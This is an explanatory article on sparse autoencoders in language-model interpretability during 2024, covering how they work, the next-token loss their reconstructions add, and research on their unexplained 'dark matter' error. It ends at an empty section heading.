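# Warning signs about sparse autoencoders in 2024

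## Sparse autoencoders and what was hoped of them at the start of 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internals of a much larger one, usually a language model. It breaks the numbers inside the larger model into many separate parts, ideally simple enough for a person to read. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and at the start of 2024 they were its main hope. During that year, researchers, many of whom trained SAEs themselves, reported that the method lost information, missed concepts, produced misleading parts and rarely beat simpler tools.

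### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which one running vector per token passes through the whole network, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in many SAE experiments, it has 512 entries. Some layers also contain an MLP block, which processes each token separately using units called neurons.

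Language models mostly can't be understood by working out what makes each neuron fire, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Single entries of the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful. If the whole vector were rotated and the rotation undone in the weights that act on it, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason for any one entry to mean anything.

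The alternative is to look for directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A concept represented in this way is called a feature, but the term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but warned against settling on any of them too early. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are single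 directions, from the strong form, that all or nearly all are.

A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and one active feature also registers weakly as several others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they are seldom active together and the interference does little harm.

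Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed this in a small network that they trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

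If real models do the same, we should expect polysemantic neurons, and the features have to be recovered as directions that outnumber the dimensions. This means recovering a long vector from a short one, which is possible when the long vector is mostly zeros, a result known from compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues also tried to build models without superposition, but gave up because the neurons stayed polysemantic even in models trained so that only one fired at a time.

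### How an SAE works

An SAE holds a large learned dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and each latent *i* has an encoder vector eᵢ for detecting something, a bias bᵢ, and a decoder direction dᵢ for writing it back. Given an activation x, the encoder first computes how strongly each latent fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so most latents can stay silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, plus a constant vector c:

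x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers, on millions or billions of activations, to make the following loss small. The language model itself stays frozen.

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly the latents fire and so pushes the SAE to use few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find. This version, with the penalty weighted by the length of the decoder direction, comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that without the weighting, an SAE could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge, while still reconstructing the same vector. The SAEs of 2023 prevented this by fixing the length of the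 directions.

As a made-up example, suppose that activations have only two entries and the SAE has four latents. One latent fires on legal text and has the direction (1, 0), one fires on computer code, with (−1, 0), one on plural nouns, with (0, 1), and one on past-tense verbs, with (0, −1). Opposite directions work well for concepts that rarely occur on the same token. Each encoder vector equals its latent's decoder direction, each bias is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.2. The token is "damages" in a contract, with activation (3, 2).

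The legal latent fires at 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and the plural latent at 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The code and past-tense latents get −3.1 and −2.1, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns 2.9 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 1.9). So two latents rebuild the activation, and a person can read it as "legal, and plural". The squared error is 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.96, and the loss is 0.98.

The SAE does not output the exact values, 3 and 2, because the error would then be zero but the penalty would be 0.2 × 5 = 1.00, which is worse than 0.98. The L1 penalty pushes the SAE to underestimate. In the simple case where latents do not interfere, the best value for a feature of true strength g is g − λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. This effect is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from early 2024, tested SAEs with 2,048 latents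 on Pythia-70M and found that the rebuilt activations had on average less than 90% of the true length in every layer but the last. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of several later redesigns, which addresses the problem by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their strength.

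Some vocabulary goes with the method. Dictionary size is the number of latents, four in the example and anywhere from hundreds to tens of millions in practice. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE; on "damages" the count was two. L0 and reconstruction error pull against each other. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, Anthropic reported these values:

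| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 |

A dead latent is one that never fires on a large sample of text. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired across 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Dead latents waste capacity and mean that the SAE has learned less than its dictionary size suggests.

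Training a larger dictionary on the same activations often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of true features, which small dictionaries summarise and larger ones represent in more detail. They also conceded that on some theories the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

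The name "feature splitting" is a little misleading, because it describes the splitting of latents. A latent is a unit of the SAE, whereas a feature, if it exists at all, is part of the model. Most of the early papers use "feature" for both; Templeton and colleagues, for instance, define the units of their SAE as "features". Whether a given latent captures a feature has to be tested by experiment, and much of the argument of 2024 was about how often it does.

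### The two papers of 2023

Two teams, in papers a few weeks apart, convinced the field that sparse autoencoders worked on language models. The earlier paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with dictionaries from half to eight times as large as the activation. Their main evidence came from scoring the latents automatically. GPT-4 described each latent after looking at text on which it fired, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other text. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, the latents scored higher than single entries of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA)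 and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard statistical decompositions.

The latents' advantage was large in early layers, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Individual scores also varied a lot. The first five latents in one dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57, and the lowest-scoring one had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object".

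The same paper also has a causal test, which is arguably better evidence. The model had to finish sentences like "Alice gave a snack to ___", where the right answer is a name from the sentence before. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a variant with a different name, then copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one, counting how many they had to copy before the model's prediction changed to match the variant's. This took fewer latents than principal components. They also found a latent that fired only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s", as hoped.

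Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a much smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, in much more depth. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and did most of their analysis on the SAE with 4,096. A blinded annotator, who was one of the authors, rated how well he could interpret a sample of 162 latents and neurons, on a scale up to 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a guess. The test was small, but the gap was very large. One latent, unlike any neuron, tracked Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent fired.

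Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that the core results held up. He also found that more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these rare latents had learned the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

### Three hopes

The excitement that followed mixed together three separate hopes. An SAE could satisfy any one of them and fail the others.

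One hope was that the latents would be readable. Each would respond to only one concept (in the jargon, it would be monosemantic), and a short description would capture when it fires and what it does. The 2023 papers were strongest on this point, though they measured readability by the judgement of either one person or a language model.

Researchers also hoped that SAEs would give a complete account of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues had argued that being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a big step towards showing that a model could not behave in certain ways, such as deliberately deceiving people, and towards catching dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues called this "enumerative safety" and described it as an ambitious dream. It requires far more than readable features, because an incomplete list cannot rule anything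 out, and the early SAEs were incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In the one-layer model, the reconstruction from the 4,096-latent SAE recovered 79% of the loss that the model incurs when the MLP layer is deleted, and the largest SAE recovered 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no kink in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They tentatively took this as evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

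People also hoped that SAEs would be useful. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let people detect when a particular feature activates, change a model's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down, and check whether the model relies on some property of the input when it answers. Cunningham and colleagues likewise hoped for more "transparency and steerability". For this purpose an SAE can be incomplete, even somewhat unreadable, as long as it does a job better than existing tools. Neither paper focused on that comparison. Their baselines were other ways of finding directions without labels, such as PCA, and did not include simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

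Many people thought the remaining work was a matter of effort. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a large part of the mechanistic interpretability agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind that leading AI companies are good at. On that view, bigger dictionaries and more computing power would close most of the gaps.

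## The next-token loss added by sparse autoencoder reconstructions

Those gaps looked larger or smaller depending on how researchers measured them. The most direct measurement is the splicing test, in which researchers run the language model on ordinary text and replace each token's activation x at one chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. The later layers then compute the model's predictions from x̂. If the SAE has kept everything those layers need, the predictions will barely change.

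The usual measure is next-token loss. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. An average loss of 2 means the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 13.5%, and an average loss of 3 means it is about 5%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the rise in perplexity that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia-70M corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.47.

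### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.2 or 0.5 is hard to judge by itself, so many SAE papers turned it into a percentage, called loss recovered. Researchers measure the loss once more with the activation replaced by zeros (zero ablation), and work out how much of that damage the SAE avoids:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

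Deleting the residual stream removes even the current token's identity from the later layers' input, so the model's predictions become about as good as guessing. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. This high loss makes the score's denominator very large, so it's easy to score above 90%.

Suppose the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even though the typical probability of the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

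In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, part of a Google DeepMind progress update, Conmy and Nanda (2024) used an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of around 60 on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL. They didn't think it was a particularly good SAE, since most of its latents were dead. Splicing it in raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zero ablation raised it above 10, so they reported a loss recovered of about 97.5%. The rise of 0.18 means that the typical probability of the right token fell by about a sixth. Readers can work this out because Conmy and Nanda printed the underlying losses. Not every paper did, and readers can't calculate the rise in loss from the percentage alone.

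Percentages from different parts of a model aren't comparable either. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported was relative to deleting one MLP layer, which usually does far less damage than deleting the residual stream. An SAE that scores 79% relative to deleting an MLP layer may therefore add less to the loss than one that scores 97% relative to deleting the residual stream. Researchers also had no agreed threshold for a good SAE. *Attention SAEs scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) presents recovering more than 80% of the loss as a sign that its SAEs "seem good".

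### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the smallest model of its family. Each has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens (*GPT2 Small SAEs*, 2024). Many people used them. Bloom thought the reconstructions were pretty good. The model's next-token loss was normally about 3.3, and it stayed below 3.6 when the reconstructions from any one of the SAEs replaced the original activations.

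A commenter replied that 0.3 was a large increase. On the Pile, a large text dataset, it's roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has about seven times as many parameters. A single SAE also added this much loss by itself. Tracing a computation through the network would require SAEs at several layers at once, and their errors would add up, possibly worse than linearly, unless they all failed on the same parts of the activations. The commenter asked whether anyone had tried talking to the spliced model to see what was wrong with it.

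Another participant guessed that the comparison was about right but pointed out that the two losses came from different text and different tokenizers. Bloom agreed. He hadn't tried more than one SAE at a time or sampled text from the spliced model, and a few brief experiments with earlier SAEs had shown no obvious pattern in the errors. He suggested amending his claim to say that the scores were good compared with his previous results. It bothered him quite a bit that SAEs didn't do better, but he thought the problem was well defined and the community could work on it. He also compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, where a fairly accurate measurement can still give a very bad result when you plug it back in, because getting one or two letters of a gene wrong can kill the bacterium you put it into.

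The main disagreement in the same thread was whether the added loss matters at all. One participant argued that it matters if the SAE has to stand in for the whole model, but not for explaining narrow tasks, monitoring or steering. The commenter replied that if an SAE does badly across ordinary text, its latents are probably not the variables the model computes with. Almost any method gets a perfect reconstruction on narrow enough text. With a single token, you could call the one vector to be explained "the feature", but that explanation would be useless for the next prompt. The commenter thought that a network must reuse a limited set of general algorithms across tasks, so explanations that only work one task at a time have probably missed them. In that case we shouldn't trust what they imply about behaviour, such as deception, in new situations.

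The reply was that large models may well get their abilities from a huge number of dumb heuristics, in which case there are few general algorithms to miss. The person who replied conceded that neither side could prove its case. Of the three hopes people had for SAEs, the added loss clearly weakens the hope of a complete account. We can infer much less from it about whether the latents are readable or useful.

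### Long texts and benchmarks

We can't tell from an average loss what the model has become worse at. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) tested Bloom's SAEs in two ways he hadn't tried before.

Anders and Bloom first ran GPT-2 small on passages of 1,024 tokens, but the SAEs had been trained only on passages of 128 tokens. The reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the added loss were reasonable up to 128 tokens and rose sharply beyond that, most of all in layers 1 to 4. They thought that training on longer passages would probably fix this, though they couldn't rule out that long passages are simply harder. Either way, the added loss measured on short passages can badly understate the added loss on long ones.

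Anders and Bloom then tried Lambada, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage and must predict a particular next word. GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. Splicing in an SAE at an early layer did little harm, but splicing one in at a late layer lowered accuracy noticeably. The loss didn't closely track accuracy. The SAEs at layers 10 and 11 produced about the same loss on the benchmark, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with the one at layer 11. For the same prompt, one layer's SAE could raise the probability of the right answer while another's lowered it, so Anders and Bloom described the errors as "quasi-random".

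They also ran an experiment that bears on the commenter's worry about errors adding up. They replaced the activations at an early layer with an SAE's reconstruction, let the model run on, and checked how well the SAEs at later layers reconstructed the resulting activations. The later SAEs mostly had larger errors and more active latents. The layer 9 SAE did worse whichever earlier layer they had replaced. Anders and Bloom said they didn't understand these results well enough to dwell on them, and they did not report the loss with all twelve SAEs in place.

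### GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) expressed the added loss in a more meaningful unit. The team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The SAE kept a fixed number of latents active on each token. Only 7% of its latents were dead, far fewer than in earlier SAEs of that size.

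By the usual measure, this SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues put that number in a footnote because they thought the zero-ablation baseline was so weak that even an SAE that explained very little could score highly. Instead, they asked how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the spliced model. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so they could find the spliced model's loss on that curve and read off the compute. It was 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

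This unit fixes the worst problem with loss recovered. As models get better, each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are 0.5. Loss recovered gives both rises the same score if zero ablation increases the loss by the same amount in both cases. The compute figure can still mislead. A figure of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's concepts, since a model trained on a tenth of the compute would share many of them. Calculating the figure also requires a reliable scaling curve for the model, which few people outside the large companies have. A critic who tried to convert the scores of other SAEs found this hard for most papers, and guessed that most would fall between 1% and 10%, or worse.

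OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists the added loss among the limitations, describing the resulting performance as "equivalent to a model trained with roughly 10x less compute". It adds that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. On this view, the gap is still a matter of scale, and at least one of the researchers involved was hopeful about closing it. He wrote in an online discussion of the paper that, with a trusted recipe for finding the right units, the engineering needed to capture all of a model's behaviour was doable and might add about a year. He was less sure how hard it would be to identify the structures they were looking for.

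Researchers later found ways to reduce the added loss without a bigger dictionary. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that reconstructions "still cause a significant increase" in loss. Its method slightly adjusts the language model's weights and leaves the SAE unchanged. On a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, this removed 30% to 55% of the added loss, but the model being interpreted is then slightly different from the original. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) recommends a short extra round of training for the SAE itself. Small corrections to the SAE's output gave about 60% of the benefit of this training when used alone, and little further benefit when combined with it.

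### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

An SAE's reconstruction always differs somewhat from the true activation, and any change to an activation could worsen the model's predictions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024), Wes Gurnee asked whether an SAE's errors worsen predictions more than arbitrary errors of the same size.

He used Bloom's SAEs on 2 million tokens. For each token he measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, ε = ‖x − x̂‖, and then moved x by exactly ε in a random direction. So he had two wrong activations, equally far from the true one, and could splice in each. Besides the loss, he measured the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities P and the new ones Q:

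KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. Gurnee preferred this measure to the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If two models both give that token 10% but otherwise favour different words, their losses match and loss recovered is perfect. One commenter wasn't convinced that SAEs need to be so faithful, since some of the differences among wrong tokens may just be noise.

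Gurnee also included some controls. The table shows what happened when he replaced the activations of all tokens at one layer.

| Replacement for x | What it tests | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE reconstruction x̂ | the SAE itself | high |
| x̂ stretched to the length of x | whether restoring the length helps | slightly higher |
| Random vector at distance ε from x | an error of equal size | much lower |
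| Random vector at the same angle to x as x̂ | an error of equal angle | much lower |
| x shrunk to the length of x̂ | shrinkage alone | almost zero |

Depending on the layer, the KL divergence for the reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times that for a random vector at the same distance from the true activation, and the rise in loss was about 2 to 4 times as large. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Shortening the true activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the harm came from the direction of the error. A researcher who had worked on shrinkage objected that this tests only for uniform shrinkage, whereas the penalty may suppress some latents much more than others. Gurnee thought this was plausible.

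He tested whether the gap came from errors compounding over many tokens, since the SAE's errors might be correlated from token to token while the random ones aren't. He spliced in the reconstruction of only one token, the 32nd, in each of 16,000 passages and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The gap remained, and for that token and the next it was still more than twofold in nearly every layer. He also compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random vectors each. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as the random vectors, and many were far worse. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens did badly, though a token that did badly at one layer tended to do badly at others. On a different set of SAEs, trained on the outputs of attention heads, the reconstructions were only 0.9 to 1.7 times as harmful as random errors.

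Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the reconstruction error might not make them more faithful. But he also listed reasons he might be wrong. Both sets of SAEs were for GPT-2, and they might be undertrained. The L1 penalty might discourage SAEs from representing features that are active very often, such as a token's position in the text, which takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The random vectors might also be an unfair comparison.

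He explained this last possibility with the example of a model whose activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly lie in 500 of them, and which uses only those 500. A random error of length ε spreads over all 1,000 dimensions, so its component in the 500 that the model uses has a length of only about 0.71ε. If the harm grows with the square of that length, this alone would account for a factor of two.

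Most commenters didn't take the result as evidence against SAEs. One suspected that equal-sized noise was "not a fair comparison, for some reason", rather than that SAEs were fundamentally broken. Another saw the result as tentative evidence *in favour of* SAEs. They argued that later layers read the activation's value along particular feature directions and treat small values as noise. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of those directions, so it barely changes any of the values and the model filters it out. If SAEs learn the right directions but get the strengths slightly wrong, their errors change a few values a lot, and so should do more harm than random ones. Gurnee liked the argument but replied that it predicts reconstructions would always be among the worst cases, and many weren't.

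A commenter's partial replication gave mixed results. It covered the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, comparing SAE errors with random errors of equal angle. For the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0, the random error was much worse than the SAE's, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 against 0.46. That layer was unusually sensitive to any disturbance. The commenter left the residual stream, where Gurnee had his main results, for later.

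### What later work made of it

The important test was a comparison with a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed activations towards other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching statistics. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this baseline looks too damaging, because moving x towards another activation also subtracts part of x, which does a lot of harm on its own.

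They replaced it with the difference between two activations that have nothing to do with x. If activations are sums of features, then

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

where dᵢ is now the direction of a true feature and fᵢ its strength. The difference is a random mixture of things that the model represents, so it stays in the part of the space that the model uses. They moved x by ε in such a direction and reran Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens.

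Lee and Heimersheim replicated his original finding that the SAE's reconstructions did much more harm than random vectors at the same distance. Against the new baseline, however, the KL divergences were generally close, and they concluded that the errors were "no longer pathologically high". The match varied considerably between layers, which they did not explain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that the effect "disappears" with the new baseline, which is a bit stronger than what Lee and Heimersheim showed.

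Two other results fit the milder reading. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the model responds to reconstructions mostly as it does to real activations, with a small systematic shift that suggests some lost information. Gao and colleagues found that when they enlarged the dictionary while keeping L0 fixed, the added loss fell smoothly along with the squared error. So for SAEs trained the same way, a smaller reconstruction error did mean better predictions, contrary to what Gurnee had feared.

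His measurement was therefore right, but "pathological" was probably the wrong word for the errors. An SAE's error does roughly as much harm as a displacement of the same size made out of real activations. That is still not a good result for SAEs, because it means the errors lie in directions the model uses, and they add the same loss whichever baseline they are compared with.

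## Dark matter, the part of the activations left unexplained

If an SAE's errors lie in directions that the model uses, they probably contain something worth knowing. In 2024 people started calling this unexplained part of the activations "dark matter", after the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. The phrase had two meanings, which are easy to confuse.

### Rare features and error vectors

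In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used "dark matter" to mean features that a model has but that are too rare for an SAE to learn. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found about 13 million features in a Claude model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about which streets cross. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He also thought there might be huge numbers of extremely rare features for memorised text.

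Olah compared SAEs to a telescope. The first ones showed only the brightest stars, the most common and important features, and better ones would show fainter stars. Most features might stay hidden for good unless someone found a way to train dictionaries orders of magnitude more efficiently. He thought this was possible but very uncertain. *Decoding Dark Matter*, a paper from later that year on specialised SAEs for rare concepts, uses "dark matter" in the same sense.

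In October 2024, Engels and colleagues used "dark matter" to mean the error vector x − x̂. The size of this error is not a reliable measure of how many features an SAE has missed. A feature that is active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE could miss most of a model's features and still reconstruct its activations almost perfectly. An SAE could also have a latent for every feature and still leave a large error, by getting the features' directions or strengths slightly wrong.

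### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues started from a result from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who had plotted reconstruction error against dictionary size. The best fit was a power law plus a constant, meaning the error levels off above zero no matter how many latents the SAE has. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain something with a denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, which a sparse dictionary can't represent.

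To find out what was in the error, Engels and colleagues wrote each activation as the reconstruction plus an error, e(x) = x − x̂. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation alone, so that

e(x) ≈ Bx

The linear error is Bx, the part of the SAE error e(x) that a linear map B (plus a constant) predicts from the activation x. The nonlinear error is the remainder, e(x) − Bx. One version of the paper swaps these two definitions, but the intended meaning is clear from the rest of the text.

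The made-up SAE from earlier shows why this split might be informative. Suppose it had no latents for plural nouns or past-tense verbs. It would rebuild "damages", with activation (3, 2), as (2.9, 0), leaving an error of (0.1, 2). A linear map that keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero predicts (0, 2), and it would get the second entry right on every other token too. The remaining 0.1 comes from shrinkage. It stays at 0.1 however strong the legal feature is, and it is −0.1 on computer code. A linear map can't predict this error, because the map's output has to grow with the strength of the feature. So a linear map can predict the error from a missing feature, but not always the error from an existing latent's mistake.

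The real experiments mostly used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and included dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents at a range of sparsity levels. Engels and colleagues ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the map on 150,000 of the resulting activations and tested it on the other 97,000.

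Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 30% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, which the paper summarises as about half. Shrinkage doesn't explain this result. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if the map were only correcting for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

The length of the error was even easier to predict. The researchers fitted a single direction a so that a · x would match the squared length ‖e(x)‖². At layer 20, this explained 86% to 95% of the variance in squared length. Except in the first few layers, it was a much better predictor than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's loss.

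If an SAE's error is made of sparse, nearly perpendicular missing features, a linear function of the activation x should be able to predict the error's squared length. Suppose the SAE is missing two features with perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, and that they have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are active. Let a = 2v₁ + 3v₂. When both features are active, the error is 2v₁ + 3v₂, which contributes 4 + 9 = 13 to a · x, the same as the error's squared length. When only the first is active, both numbers are 4.

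Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs with an L0 of about 60, multiplying the smaller one's error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger one's error well. The prediction got worse as the difference in size grew, but stayed good overall. Researchers can therefore tell, before training a large SAE, which tokens it will reconstruct badly.

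### Introduced error

Engels and colleagues proposed a model of activations that would account for these results. It assumes that only some of what the activation holds consists of features with single directions:

x = Σᵢ gᵢ vᵢ + Dense(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of a true feature, gᵢ is its strength on this token, and Dense(x) is everything that doesn't fit in a small set of directions, whether noise or some more complicated structure. Suppose the SAE learns the m most common features, and learns each of them imperfectly, as fᵢdᵢ. Then its error has three parts:

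e(x) = Σ_{i>m} gᵢ vᵢ + Dense(x) + Σ_{i≤m} (gᵢ vᵢ − fᵢ dᵢ)

The last sum is what they call introduced error, since the SAE's architecture and sparsity constraint cause it.

| Part of the error | Can a linear map predict it? | Does a bigger dictionary reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing features | mostly | yes |
| Dense part | mostly, if it occupies its own directions | no |
| Introduced error | no, by assumption | no |

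Nobody can directly check the hypothesis in the table, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Engels and colleagues instead tested their method on an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, treating them as if they were activations. They hid some of the latents, added noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions, the method failed even without noise. They suggested that this was because random directions lack the structure of SAE directions. So the interpretation relies on real features being arranged like SAE latents, which is partly what is in question.

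Nonlinear error is the part of the error that a linear map from x fails to predict, so it doesn't have to come from nonlinear features. In this model, most of it comes from the SAE.

### Four tests of nonlinear error

To test whether the two components really are different, Engels and colleagues repeated the length prediction on each. The squared length of the original activation was almost perfectly predictable, as expected for a sum of many single-direction features. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable, which suggests that it contains fewer such features.

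They also trained new SAEs on each component of the error from an SAE with 16,000 latents, where the two components were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error. The latents for the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable, on an automated score like the one Cunningham and colleagues had used. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the nonlinear error clearly has some structure, since an SAE could explain 41% of its variance.

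The third experiment used the splicing test, adding one component of the error back to the reconstruction at a time. Each component reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps reduced it slightly more than expected. So the nonlinear error does affect the model's predictions, and it probably accounts for about half of the added loss for the SAE with 16,000 latents. This also fits the later reading of Gurnee's result.

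Finally, they added the length of the nonlinear error to their predictions of how badly a larger SAE would do on each token. This would be expected to help if that part of the error persists as dictionaries grow, and it reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

I find none of these differences striking on its own.

 The clearest evidence that there are two kinds of error comes from what happens as dictionaries grow.

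### What a bigger SAE can fix

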